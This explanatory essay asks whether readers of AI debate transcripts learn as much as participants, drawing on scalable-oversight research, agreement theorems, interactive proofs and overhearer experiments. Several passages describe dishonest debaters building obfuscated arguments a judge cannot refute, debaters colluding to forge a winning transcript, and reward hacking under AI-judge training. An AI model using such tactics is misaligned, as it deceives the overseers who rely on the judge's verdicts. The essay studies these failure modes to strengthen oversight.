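# Do readers of a debate transcript learn as much as the people who took part?

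## What is being compared when we ask who learns more from a debate?

Debate is a proposed method of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems that keep working as the systems become more capable than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, follows or reads the argument and decides which answer is right. The method can only succeed if someone outside the argument learns enough from it to decide well. One reason to doubt this is that someone reading a transcript afterwards can't ask for a missing step, as a participant could.

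### From a question to a training signal

Developers train language models partly on human feedback. People rate or compare answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that people rate highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns only to sound truthful.

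Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way round this. They observed that a person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture, and can only recognise good performance of others, such as a robot's backflip. In harder cases, an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to find unaided. A second AI system could point out a flaw, but the supposed flaw might be bogus, so the first system needs a chance to reply, the second needs a chance to answer that reply, and the continued exchange becomes a debate.

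In the game Irving and colleagues described, two systems see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which a judge names one the winner and the other loses. The scheme depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treated as a question for experiments.

Their small example is about where to go on vacation. Alice, one of the two systems, answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Alaska now looks better. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, the judge picks Bali and Bob wins. By then the judge has changed their mind twice, each time because of a fact that one of the systems had and the judge did not.

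The verdict then becomes a numerical reward, 1 for Bob, who won, and 0 for Alice, who lost. A training algorithm makes the kind of statement that earned the reward more likely. The same network can play both parts, as chess programs do when they practise against themselves. The reward can also be a fraction. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge voted eight times on each exchange about a mathematics problem. If six votes went to the system defending its solution, that system received 0.75 and its critic 0.25.

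After training, the system can answer without a debate. The judge's job is therefore rather narrow. Verdicts need to be right often enough that honesty is the better strategy, because every wrong verdict rewards whatever misled the judge. The judge in the vacation example doesn't need to come away understanding passports.

### Consultancy, the usual comparison

To find out whether the second debater helps, researchers need a version without one, so Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy. A single consultant argues for one of two answers, with a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong one. The judge sees both answers, questions the consultant and then decides. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limit so that the judge could get as much argument per round as from two debaters. They meant consultancy as a worst-case version of training on human feedback. *Human-LLM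 Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person who questions a single chatbot before accepting its answer is in a position similar to the judge's.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, however, that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that a win for debate over consultancy amounts to finding that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

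One fix is to let the consultant choose which answer to defend. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses this "open consultancy" as its main baseline. Open consultancy has the opposite problem, which Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate by imagining a judge who believes whatever the AI chooses to say. Current models mostly choose correct answers, so this judge would score very well without supervising the AI at all. A judge's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how often the advice was wrong.

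### Four positions around one argument

An assigned debater defends an answer that someone else picked and is rewarded for persuading the judge, so it gains nothing by changing its mind. In the finished system that Irving and colleagues wanted, both sides may choose their answers and may even agree. For experiments, however, they assigned one side to be honest and the other to lie. Later researchers have mostly assigned sides too, so that somebody always argues for the wrong answer.

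A participant in a free discussion can hold any view, drop it halfway through, or ask what the other person meant. AI researchers also run free discussions among several models, which have no judge and end in a vote. Confusingly, these are often called debates too.

A judge who can ask questions is somewhere between a reader and a debater. In the interactive debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge commented in every round, stated a current probability for each answer, and chose when to stop. The debaters saw those probabilities, so they could address that judge's remaining doubts.

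A reader has none of these powers. In the static debate setup of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the judge receives the transcript only after the last round. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) summarizes the 2018 proposal in the same way, with the user reading the conversation at the end and declaring a winner.

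If a "participant" is anyone who speaks in the exchange and can get an answer, then debaters are participants, and so is a judge who asks questions. But AI debaters are unusual participants because they usually start with the knowledge the judge lacks. Irving and colleagues recommended arranging experiments this way. Systems that reason better than people were not available, so they substituted an advantage in knowledge for one in reasoning by giving the debaters information hidden from the judge. Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a science-fiction story, while the judge saw only short quoted passages from it.

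Other experiments use no hidden text. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, paired a strong model as debater with people who had no expertise in the topic. The debater's advantage is then harder to define. As Irving asked in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?"

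In either arrangement, the debaters have little to learn from each other. Irving and colleagues assumed that fully trained debaters would already be using the best arguments available, and noted that in human discussion, by contrast, both sides learn as they go.

"Who learns more?" covers two separate questions: whether the reader learns as much as a participant who began equally ignorant, and whether the reader learns what the debaters knew from the start. In a poor debate, a reader could learn as much as the participant while both still knew far less than the debaters. A different debate could leave the participant almost as well informed as the debaters, with the reader far behind.

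Even a judge who always picks the right answer has not learned everything the debaters know. The vacation debate, for example, follows one line of argument about passports and leaves out Bali's beaches and Alaska's summers. Experiments on debate mostly measure how often judges reach the correct verdict, which is easier than understanding the subject.

### The measures

Two quantities describe what happens to one person or group:

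update = belief after the exchange − belief before it

accuracy gain = share of answers correct after − share correct before

An update can move someone towards the truth or away from it. Someone who goes from 50% to 70% confidence in a false answer has updated by 20 points and learned nothing true. Even an update towards the truth may not improve accuracy. A judge who goes from 55% to 95% confidence in the right answer would have picked that answer anyway, so the accuracy gain is zero. Carro and colleagues collected data on both updates and accuracy by asking judges for an answer and a confidence rating before and after the debate. Khan and colleagues instead used as their baseline a "naive" judge who saw only the question and the two possible answers.

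Two ratios then correspond to the two questions:

reader's share = reader's update or accuracy gain ÷ participant's, for the same exchange

share of the gap closed = (accuracy after debate − accuracy alone) ÷ (accuracy with full information − accuracy alone)

The second has the same form as "performance gap recovered", a measure that *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) takes from earlier work on training strong models on labels from a weaker model.

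In an invented example, a judge answers 60% of questions correctly alone and 80% after reading debates, and would answer 90% correctly with everything the debaters know. Reading the debates therefore closes two thirds of the gap, or 20 of 30 points. A participant who also starts at 60%, joins in the exchanges and ends at 85% gains 25 points, so the judge gains four fifths as much as the participant. If the comparison is instead with a debater who knew the material all along and scored 90% both before and after, that ratio is undefined because the debater gained nothing, but the judge has still closed two thirds of the gap.

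That ratio needs a ceiling, which researchers can measure reliably mainly in the hidden-text setting, where they can give the judge the text. In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues could run their "with article" condition only on tasks that came with an article. No document contains everything a stronger model understands about a mathematics problem, so any ceiling there, such as the debater's own score, is a proxy.

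Both ratios behave badly when the number underneath is small or negative. Some further invented cases, in percentage points of accuracy, show how:

| Participant's gain | Reader's gain | Reader's share | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| +25 | +20 | 80% | Both learned, the reader somewhat less |
| +2 | +1 | 50% | Hardly anyone learned anything |
| −5 | −10 | 200% | Both got worse, the reader more so |
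| −5 | +5 | −100% | The exchange misled one and helped the other |

In the 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues use the same arithmetic as the second row to report that debate training recovered about 45% of a performance gap. However, they measure the trained system's own accuracy at mathematics, with no reader involved. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% with ordinary training on an AI judge's verdicts, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% with training on the true answers. The 45% is therefore about two points out of a gap of less than five, and they say plainly that the absolute effect is small.

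Changes in accuracy can also be negative. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges were slightly less accurate after consultancy than before it. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) calls the gap-recovered measure invalid when a weak model already outperforms its supposed ceiling. A ratio is therefore worth quoting only alongside the raw changes used to calculate it.

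Averages can also hide individual changes. If half the participants become more confident in an answer and the other half become less confident by the same amount, the average change is zero, even though everyone's confidence changed.

### Giving the same words to someone else

The cleanest way to measure how much readers learn relative to participants is the matched-reader design, which psychologists call a yoked design. Two people with no special knowledge of a question state their beliefs about it. A coin toss decides which of them takes part in the debate. The other later reads the full transcript, and both state their beliefs again. The experimenter repeats this with many pairs and divides the readers' average change by the participants' average change. The averages are taken first because a single pair's ratio is undefined if the participant's beliefs don't change.

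The participant and the reader in each pair see the same words, so the words cannot explain a difference in what they learn. That leaves the differences between their roles. The participant chooses the questions, has to put thoughts into words, and gets replies fitted to their own confusion. The reader gets replies fitted to someone else's confusion, and that poor fit should count as part of the reader's loss. There are also less interesting differences, such as the reader's ability to skim, so a careful experimenter checks time and attention.

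Many comparisons change the text along with the role. Suppose judges who can ask questions do better than judges who read a finished debate. Asking may have helped them, but their questions also changed what the debaters wrote, and a stranger might have learned just as much from reading the improved transcript. The role and the text are confounded, which leaves the result open to rival explanations, as the methods chapter *Ch8 Sources of Extraneous Variability* (2013) explains. A third group that only reads the interactive transcripts would separate the two effects. The difference between the questioning judges and this group would be due to the role, and the difference between this group and the readers of static debates would be due to the text.

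Consultancy is an even worse guide on this point because, compared with a static debate, it both removes one side of the argument and lets the judge ask questions. A difference in accuracy between the two could come from either change, or from both if their effects partly cancel.

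## Would a perfect reasoner lose anything by only reading the exchange?

A reader who draws every valid conclusion from a transcript misses nothing through inattention, so anything this ideal reader still loses comes from not having taken part. If the speakers are honest and share the reader's starting assumptions, the reader ends up believing what they believe. In other exchanges, a participant can come away almost certain while the ideal reader learns nothing.

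### Two honest speakers and a reader

A prior is the probability someone gives to an event before seeing any evidence of their own. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people with the same prior must hold equal probabilities for an event once those probabilities are common knowledge, even if their evidence differs. Common knowledge is a strong condition, requiring that both people know the two probabilities, that each knows the other knows them, and so on without end.

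Two rational people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, as long as neither speaks. Aumann showed this with a world that has four equally likely states, a, b, c and d. The event is "a or d", and the true state is a. Ann can tell only that the state is a or b, so she gives the event a probability of 1/2. Ben can tell only that it isn't d, so he says 1/3. Each can work out the other's number, but their disagreement can last because Ben can't rule out c, and in state c Ann would not know whether Ben was at 1/3 or was certain.

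Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that talking removes disagreement between two people who have the same prior and finitely many possible observations. The two take turns announcing their current probability of an event, and each revises after hearing the other. After a finite number of turns, their probabilities are the same.

Suppose someone draws one ball at random from nine numbered 1 to 9, and the question is whether its number is either 3 or 4. Ann learns only whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben learns only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is 9. Ruth, the reader, gets no hint, but she knows what kinds of hint Ann and Ben received, and she reads their announcements. The ball drawn is number 1.

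| Announcement | Numbers still open to Ruth | Ruth's probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 9 | 2/9 |
| Ann says 1/3 | 1 to 6 | 1/3 |
| Ben says 1/2 | 1 to 4 | 1/2 |
| Ann says 1/3 | 1 to 3 | 1/3 |
| Ben says 1/3 | 1 to 3 | 1/3 |

Ann knows that the number is 1, 2 or 3, and one of those three would make the answer yes, so she says 1/3. She would have said the same with 4–6, but with 7–9 she would have said 0, so everyone can rule out 7, 8 and 9. Ben knows that the number is between 1 and 4, and says 1/2. If his hint had been 5–8, he would have been left with 5 or 6 after Ann's announcement and would have said 0, so everyone can rule out 5 and 6 too. Ann then repeats 1/3. This is informative because if her hint had been 4–6, she would now know that the ball was number 4 and would have said 1. Ben therefore rules out 4 and changes his answer to 1/3. Further announcements would change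 nothing, and Ruth, who never spoke, is also at 1/3.

The reader's share is misleading here because Ruth and Ben did not start out equally ignorant. Ruth moved up by 1/9 and Ben moved down by 1/6, so her share of his update is minus two thirds, although she lost nothing compared with him. Ruth also moved away from the correct answer, which is no, but she made no mistake, since good reasoning from partial evidence sometimes leads away from the truth.

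### Why the reader catches up

The result doesn't depend on the nine balls. Call the event A, and let E be the set of states that the announcements have left open. Ann, Ben and Ruth all know E. Suppose that announcements have stopped carrying information, so that Ann would state the same probability, q, whichever state in E were the true one. Her private information divides E into separate cells E₁, E₂ and so on, and in every cell her probability for A is q:

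P(A and Eⱼ) = q × P(Eⱼ)

Adding up over all the cells gives

P(A and E) = q × P(E), and therefore P(A given E) = q

Ruth knows only E, so her probability is also q. The same calculation applies to Ben, so his probability must be q too. This is essentially Aumann's proof, except that the probability given E, which is only a step in his algebra, is here a third person's probability. The exchange must eventually reach this point, because every informative announcement rules out at least one state and there are only finitely many states.

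The calculation also works partway through the exchange. Just after Ann says q, the states still possible are exactly those in which she would have said q, so Ruth's probability is also q. As the table shows, Ruth's probability always equals the last one announced, so she can lag behind only the person who has yet to reply. If the exchange had stopped after Ben said 1/2, Ruth and Ben would both have been at 1/2, while Ann, who knew that the ball wasn't number 4, would have been at 1/3.

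A reader can lose a lot if the transcript stops early. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that for any number n there is a conversation in which two people repeat their conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and agree only at step n. Ruth would switch back and forth between the two numbers as she read, and if the last line were missing, she would never see the speakers agree.

Agreement also doesn't mean that anyone has learned much. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives an example in which Alice and Bob each roll a die in private and ask whether the results match. Whatever they roll, each puts the probability of a match at 1/6, so they agree at once. A reader reaches the same estimate, but none of the three knows whether the dice match, because Alice and Bob haven't shared their rolls. If Alice had said "I rolled a six", Bob would have known immediately, and the reader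 would have known as soon as Bob replied.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare, in the sense that almost any small change to the prior makes them disappear. Even then, the evidence can be hard to recover. If the dice are very slightly loaded, so that a six has a chance of 17.0% and a five 16.8%, Alice's exact probability reveals her roll. But the listener has to notice a difference of 0.2 percentage points and know what it means, so people who want to share evidence would do better to state it.

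### What the reader has to take on trust

The speakers need a shared prior, knowledge of what the other could have observed, and unlimited ability to work out what each number implies. Aumann's example of a coin with an unknown bias shows why the second condition matters. Someone who has seen one head and someone who has seen three heads and a tail will both put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The listener can't tell how much evidence supports that number without some idea of how many tosses the speaker might have seen.

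Ruth could skip the deductions and copy the last probability announced, because hers always equals it. This would be safe only if she had no evidence of her own and was sure that the speakers were honest, shared her prior and had made no errors. So we can learn at least as much about trust as about reading from the agreement results.

A transcript does little to show whether that trust is justified. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved that almost any finite list of alternating opinions could be the start of a conversation between two perfect reasoners. The only exception is a list in which one person claims certainty and the other fails to agree at once. For example, two people could give a probability of 1/4 four times between them and then both jump to 3/4. In the paper's example, each repetition of 1/4 rules out situations in which the speaker would have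 been certain. Someone with only the transcript could never be sure that the jump was irrational.

Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet (2021), in *Monologues, Dialogues, and Common Priors*, asked whether a record can at least show that two people did not share a prior. In their version, both speakers announce their probabilities simultaneously, round after round. The test is to add up the gaps between the two announcements, leaving aside conversations that have zero probability of happening and speakers who drift arbitrarily close to certainty. With a shared prior, the total stays finite however long the conversation goes on. The paper describes two speakers who both settle towards about 0.31, with gaps of 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. Each speaker's sequence is sensible by itself, but the gaps add up to infinity, so the two speakers can't have started from the same prior.

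The test needs an infinite transcript, because any finite part of a conversation is consistent with a shared prior. Di Tillio and colleagues also assume that people report their probabilities truthfully, reasoning that the speakers aren't competing and a false report would only spoil the information they get back. Debaters do compete, so Ruth can't just copy whichever of them spoke last.

### A record that anyone could forge

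Computer scientists have studied exchanges, called interactive proofs, in which one side has a strong incentive to lie. A prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier, who doesn't trust the prover, asks questions the prover can't predict.

In a standard illustration, a colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to them, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks, "Did I swap them?" A friend who sees the colours always knows, but one who is bluffing has to guess, and would get twenty answers right in a row only about once in a million attempts. After twenty correct answers, the colour-blind person can be almost certain that the balls differ.

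Someone who only reads the record sees a list of swaps and non-swaps with a correct answer beside each. The colour-blind person could have written that list alone by flipping a coin, or agreed on the sequence with the friend beforehand. A forged record would look exactly like a real one, so the record gives even a perfect reasoner no reason to believe the claim, although the colour-blind person went from doubt to near certainty by taking part.

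Cryptographers call a proof zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it beyond the truth of the claim. They show that a proof qualifies by describing how someone without the prover's knowledge could forge an equally convincing record of the exchange. Such a proof lets someone prove that they know a password without giving the other party anything to pass on.

None of this contradicts the agreement results. If the colour-blind person announced "I'm now almost certain" and Ruth trusted them completely, she would become almost certain too. But she can't tell from the list of answers that the questions were unpredictable, which the colour-blind person knows from tossing the coin. If the questions had come from a public source of randomness that neither side controlled, a later reader could check them and be convinced as well.

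### Letting the opponent choose the question

In a static debate, the opponent chooses what to attack and has an incentive to choose the weakest point, so the debate doesn't need a secret coin. A judge who arrives after the debate can see the attack and the reply and check the final disputed point directly.

Irving and colleagues measured the power of this arrangement using computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems need. They proved that a judge with limited time can decide any problem in the class PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, even if the computation takes an extremely long time.

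*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches the method. Suppose Alice claims that a computation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far too many for anyone to check, ends in "yes". She states what the computer's memory contains at the halfway point. Her claim now has two parts: that the start leads to this midpoint, and that the midpoint leads to the end. If the original claim is false, at least one part is false, and Bob picks it. Alice states a new midpoint for that part, and they continue. After 100 rounds a single step is left, and the judge checks it.

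The same narrowing could work for a large change to a piece of software, an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025). Bob claims that one function returns a wrong value. Alice traces through the function, and Bob disputes one call to a software library. Alice quotes the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the system runs a different version, so the judge now only has to check which version it runs.

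Interactive proofs with a single prover can also handle every problem in PSPACE, but their methods depend on the verifier's exact computation. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers it implausible that these methods could be adapted to human judgement, because that would require being able to "read the code" behind it. In a debate, the debaters can ask a person a question without knowing how that person will reach an answer.

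A debate transcript still isn't a self-contained proof, because its value depends on facts outside it. If Bob picks the true half by mistake, Alice wins with a false claim, and the last step looks correct. If Alice and Bob collude, they can produce such a record whenever they like. The reader has to trust that the opponent was trying to win and was good enough to find the flaw, much as the reader of an interactive proof has to trust that someone really tossed the coin. This is probably easier to trust when a developer has trained both debaters against each other.

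### Flaws that nobody can find

The PSPACE result assumes that Bob always knows which half is false. Real debaters have limited computing power, which can lead to the obfuscated arguments problem that Barnes and Christiano identified in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater can build an argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, though neither can say where.

In the 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. A fast test can show whether a large number is prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of one that isn't. Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two huge primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains an actual factor. Bob has run the fast test, so he knows she is wrong. But to win, he has to choose a range that contains a factor, then a smaller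 range inside it that also contains one, and so on. If there were one factor to find and ten ranges at each of ten levels, guessing would succeed once in ten billion attempts.

To a reader, Bob seems to be attacking a sound argument, because he insists there's an error but can't show where it is. Obfuscation arose in the debates Barnes and Christiano organised although nobody had set out to test for it, which suggests that the problem isn't only theoretical. A perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power would factor the number and not need the debate, so the problem exists only for readers and debaters whose reasoning or computing power is limited.

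In one solution, called doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out her complete argument in steps simple enough for a person to judge, instead of splitting claims into smaller claims. Bob then points to a faulty step. This lets an honest debater win without extraordinary computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the drawback is the length of the argument. For the software change, Alice would have to document why every part of the code works, even the parts nobody disputes.

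In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller claims, but Bob, the estimator, now gives a probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches something a person can judge. She gains in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she gets the direction right.

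In the prime number example, Bob can now admit that he doesn't know where the factor is. If one of ten ranges contains it, he gives each claim of "no factor here" a probability of 90%. Alice doesn't know where it is either, so she will most likely pick a range without a factor, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. After another round like this, he is off by about 1 point. Alice therefore gets almost nothing when neither side can find the flaw, whereas in the older procedure Bob would have lost.

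The method disadvantages honest people whose arguments are delicate. Bob can defeat a long argument by casting a little doubt on every part, so the method works for Alice only if her conclusion can survive some doubt. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability and measure it with a number, ρ (rho). If each supporting claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing.

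Suppose a conclusion depends on what most published studies found, and two thirds of them support it. A sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the conclusion, one wrong study is enough, and ρ is 50. A chain of 100 deductions in which every link is essential has a ρ of 100. Honest Bob can still beat false arguments of this kind, but honest Alice may also lose with true ones unless she finds a sturdier argument. That seems a sensible tradeoff for empirical questions, but it is a more serious drawback in mathematics, where a proof normally fails if any step does.

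The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. The amount of computing Bob must do grows exponentially with the number of pieces into which Alice splits a claim, so she can use only a few at a time. The way the original version defined stability also caused an error in its main theorem, which a revision in July 2026 corrected.

Li and colleagues removed some of these limits in October 2026 with a simpler procedure. Alice splits her claim into parts and states which are true. She loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. He can instead pick one part at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. In the example with two thirds of the studies, he picks at random among those that Alice counts as support. If her conclusion is false, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a study she has misreported, without needing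 to know which ones those are. The guarantee also covers each question, not only the average.

If the argument has d levels, Bob's chance of following a false claim all the way down is at least 1 in ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1 in 1,024, so Alice and Bob have to repeat the debate thousands of times to catch a false claim reliably. This is still far less work than checking everything, which would take about 9.5 billion checks with 99 studies at each level. Li and colleagues also proved that no procedure can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgement only by asking people questions.

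Bob's random choices make the procedure somewhat like an interactive proof again. A false claim could survive a single run most of the time, so one transcript in which Alice wins is weak evidence. A reader needs transcripts of many runs and has to trust that Alice couldn't predict Bob's choices.

### How little a judge has to read

In their 2026 paper on efficiency, Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask how much of a finished debate the judge must look at. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no symbols) that a judge must inspect, from the transcript or the original problem, to decide correctly. The judge in this model never speaks to the debaters, and so is only a reader.

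The key method is cross-examination. Alice writes out the result of every elementary operation in a computation. Bob either accepts all of her results or gives the location of one that is wrong. The judge reads that location, then checks Alice's result there against its two inputs. For a computation with s operations, the judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits. With about a million operations, that is 20 bits to locate the result and 3 to check it, and the judge can ignore everything else Alice wrote.

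Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a judge can decide everything debate can efficiently decide, including all of PSPACE, by inspecting a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. That number can't be much smaller, because if the answer depends on all n bits of the problem, the judge must inspect at least about log₂(n) bits. Letting the judge choose what to inspect at random barely helps, unlike in interactive proofs, where the verifier's power comes mostly from its random choices.

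This is an extreme case of reaching the right verdict without understanding it. If asked afterwards why the answer was yes, the judge could describe only one operation somewhere in the middle. Looking up a bit also takes a person less effort than understanding a disputed sentence about medicine or law, so 23 shouldn't be read as a count of moments of human attention.

The proofs assume debaters of unlimited ability, so Bob always finds the error and the obfuscated arguments problem can't arise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a judge could still read so little if the debaters had realistic limits, or if the judge were a language model whose workings the debaters couldn't see.

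## Does someone listening in understand and learn as much as the person being spoken to?

Real listeners, unlike a perfect reasoner, often don't know what the words in a transcript refer to, because people in conversation settle on meanings as they go. Psychologists have studied how much understanding an outsider loses as a result, mostly by asking people to pick out unusual shapes from descriptions meant for somebody else.

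### Hearing every word

The best-known of these experiments is by Schober and Clark (1989). They used tangrams, silhouettes made of triangles and other simple pieces, which one person may see as an ice skater and another as a chicken. A director described the figures one by one to a matcher, who had to pick them out and put them in order. The two could talk as much as they liked. An overhearer listened to the whole conversation and tried to do the matcher's job without speaking.

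The overhearers who listened from the beginning heard everything the matchers heard but still got fewer figures right. Those who started listening in the third round did even worse, so hearing the earlier conversation helped.

Overhearers may understand less because of the pace: a director moves on when the matcher is ready, which may be too soon for the overhearer. But Catchpole (2006) points out in *Interaction in dialogue* that Schober and Clark also let some overhearers stop and restart a recording as often as they wanted, and this didn't seem to help them. Catchpole adds that working the tape player may have distracted them, cancelling out the benefit. If pace isn't the problem, being able to reread a transcript won't solve it either.

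In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque* (2025), Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues gave new readers transcripts from an online game in which groups of two to six people typed messages to each other about the same 12 tangram figures over six rounds. The readers chose the figure they thought the group was discussing. In one experiment they were right 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing, though the players who had to identify the figures during the original game did better.

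In another experiment, Boyce and colleagues tried to separate the effect of following a game's history in order from the effect of taking part. They picked ten games in which the groups had invented unusual names for the figures. Each of 196 readers saw all 72 exchanges from one game, either in the original order or shuffled. Reading in order multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, and having been in the game multiplied them by about another 4.4. If a reader of the shuffled exchanges would get a figure right half the time, someone reading in order would get it right about 69% of the time and a participant about 91%. Most of the participants' advantage therefore remained after readers had seen the full history in order. The researchers warn that the original players may simply have put in more time and effort.

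### How speakers leave outsiders behind

Clark and Brennan (1991) describe in *Grounding in Communication* how two people make sure they understand each other. In one example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says, "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". Alan spoke the question in his first turn, but he succeeded in asking it only after Barbara had checked the part she was unsure about.

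Clark and Brennan call this process grounding. One person says something, and the other gives evidence of having understood it, such as a nod, an "uh huh", a relevant answer or continued attention. If the evidence is missing or suggests a misunderstanding, they sort the problem out. They go on when both believe the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes.

That test doesn't depend on whether an overhearer understands. In the tangram game, the director moves on once the matcher has found the figure, and can't tell if an overhearer is still looking for it.

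Grounding also changes how much people say at first. Clark and Brennan argue that partners try to keep their combined effort low, so a speaker will often offer a rough description and wait to see whether it works. In *Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion*, Rogers, Fay and Maybery (2013) found that when people typed descriptions of abstract shapes, directors who could get replies opened with shorter messages than people who knew they would get none. A matcher can ask for details missing from a short description, but an overhearer gets them only if the matcher needs them too.

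People shorten a description as they reuse it. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, quote a pair who took 54 words to agree on a figure that looked like someone trying to climb stairs. By the third round they needed 11 words, and by the sixth only four, including "stair climber". An overhearer who picked the wrong figure in round one would probably keep picking it, because the later exchanges contain so little that could reveal the mistake.

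Even without conversation, people choose their words for particular listeners. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, call this audience design. In their example, someone points at an empty chair and says, "That woman is named Veronica." The remark makes sense only to people who saw the woman sitting there a moment ago. Rogers and colleagues describe an experiment in which Fussell and Krauss asked people to write descriptions of shapes for a friend. The friend identified the shapes more accurately than a stranger did from the same text. Neither reader could ask questions, so the friend's advantage came from knowing the writer and from what the writer had chosen to write.

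### Silent members of a conversation

*It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) describes a classification by the psychologist Herbert Clark that distinguishes side participants from overhearers. Side participants belong to the conversation even when nobody is addressing them, as a colleague does who says nothing during a meeting. Overhearers, such as someone who reads the minutes, are spectators with no rights or responsibilities in the conversation.

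Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark looked at how much this difference matters to speakers. A director did six rounds of the tangram task with one matcher and then six more with a second. During the first six rounds, the second matcher was in one of four places. The table shows how long the director and second matcher took to complete their first round together, and how often the director introduced a figure as something already familiar ("the stair climber") instead of describing it afresh ("someone who looks like...").

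| Where the second matcher was before | First round together | Figures introduced as familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the director, as a side participant | 70 seconds | 86% |
| Next door, watching the figures on video with sound | 128 seconds | 50% |
| In the same room, able to hear but not see the figures | 217 seconds | 18% |
| Elsewhere, doing something unrelated | 196 seconds | 10% |

The side participants and the video watchers had seen the same figures and heard the same words without speaking. The directors knew this but still treated the video watchers as people who might not have followed. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark suggest that sitting together and being able to make eye contact let a director assume a silent person was keeping up.

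These results are about how directors spoke and how quickly the pairs worked, not how much the silent person had understood. Almost everyone finished with the figures in the right order, and some of the video watchers may have understood well while the directors spent time on unnecessary explanations.

The people who could hear but not see were no faster than complete newcomers (217 versus 196 seconds, a difference well within chance). They had listened to six rounds of descriptions without learning which shapes these referred to.

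The size of a group may also affect how well an overhearer understands it. Fay, Garrod and Carletta (2000) found that overhearers understood the agreements of ten-person groups better than those of five-person groups. They thought that people in large groups took more care to be clear because they had a wider range of listeners to satisfy. Rogers and colleagues, who included Fay, later pointed out that the result could also arise because people in large groups take longer turns and interrupt less, and because an overhearer may hear more points of view.

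Rogers and colleagues tested whether speakers plan for the size of their audience by asking 100 people to write descriptions of shapes for themselves or for one, four or nine others. People wrote more for others than for themselves, but no more for nine readers than for one. In typed conversations, larger groups exchanged more words, mainly because the matchers contributed more. New readers then understood the transcripts from groups of two, three and five equally well. This counts against the idea that speakers deliberately adjust to the size of their audience. But the conversations involved at most five people and concerned the names of shapes, where there is much less to discuss, so this was not a repeat of the 2000 study.

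### Why a dialogue is easier to follow than a monologue

Fox Tree (1999) recorded people describing tangrams, some to a listener who had to stay silent and some to a listener who could talk freely, then played the recordings to overhearers. The overhearers identified more figures correctly after the dialogues than after the monologues. Monologues might have been easier for an outsider to follow, since two people in conversation fit their talk closely to each other, while a speaker who expects no questions has a reason to be thorough and isn't interrupted.

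Catchpole repeated the comparison with 72 students and tried to find out where the benefit came from. Each student chose from 20 tangrams, so guessing would have been right 5% of the time. The recordings were monologues, dialogues, or dialogues with the listener's words cut out. Catchpole also varied whether the speaker was describing the figure for the first, second or eighth time.

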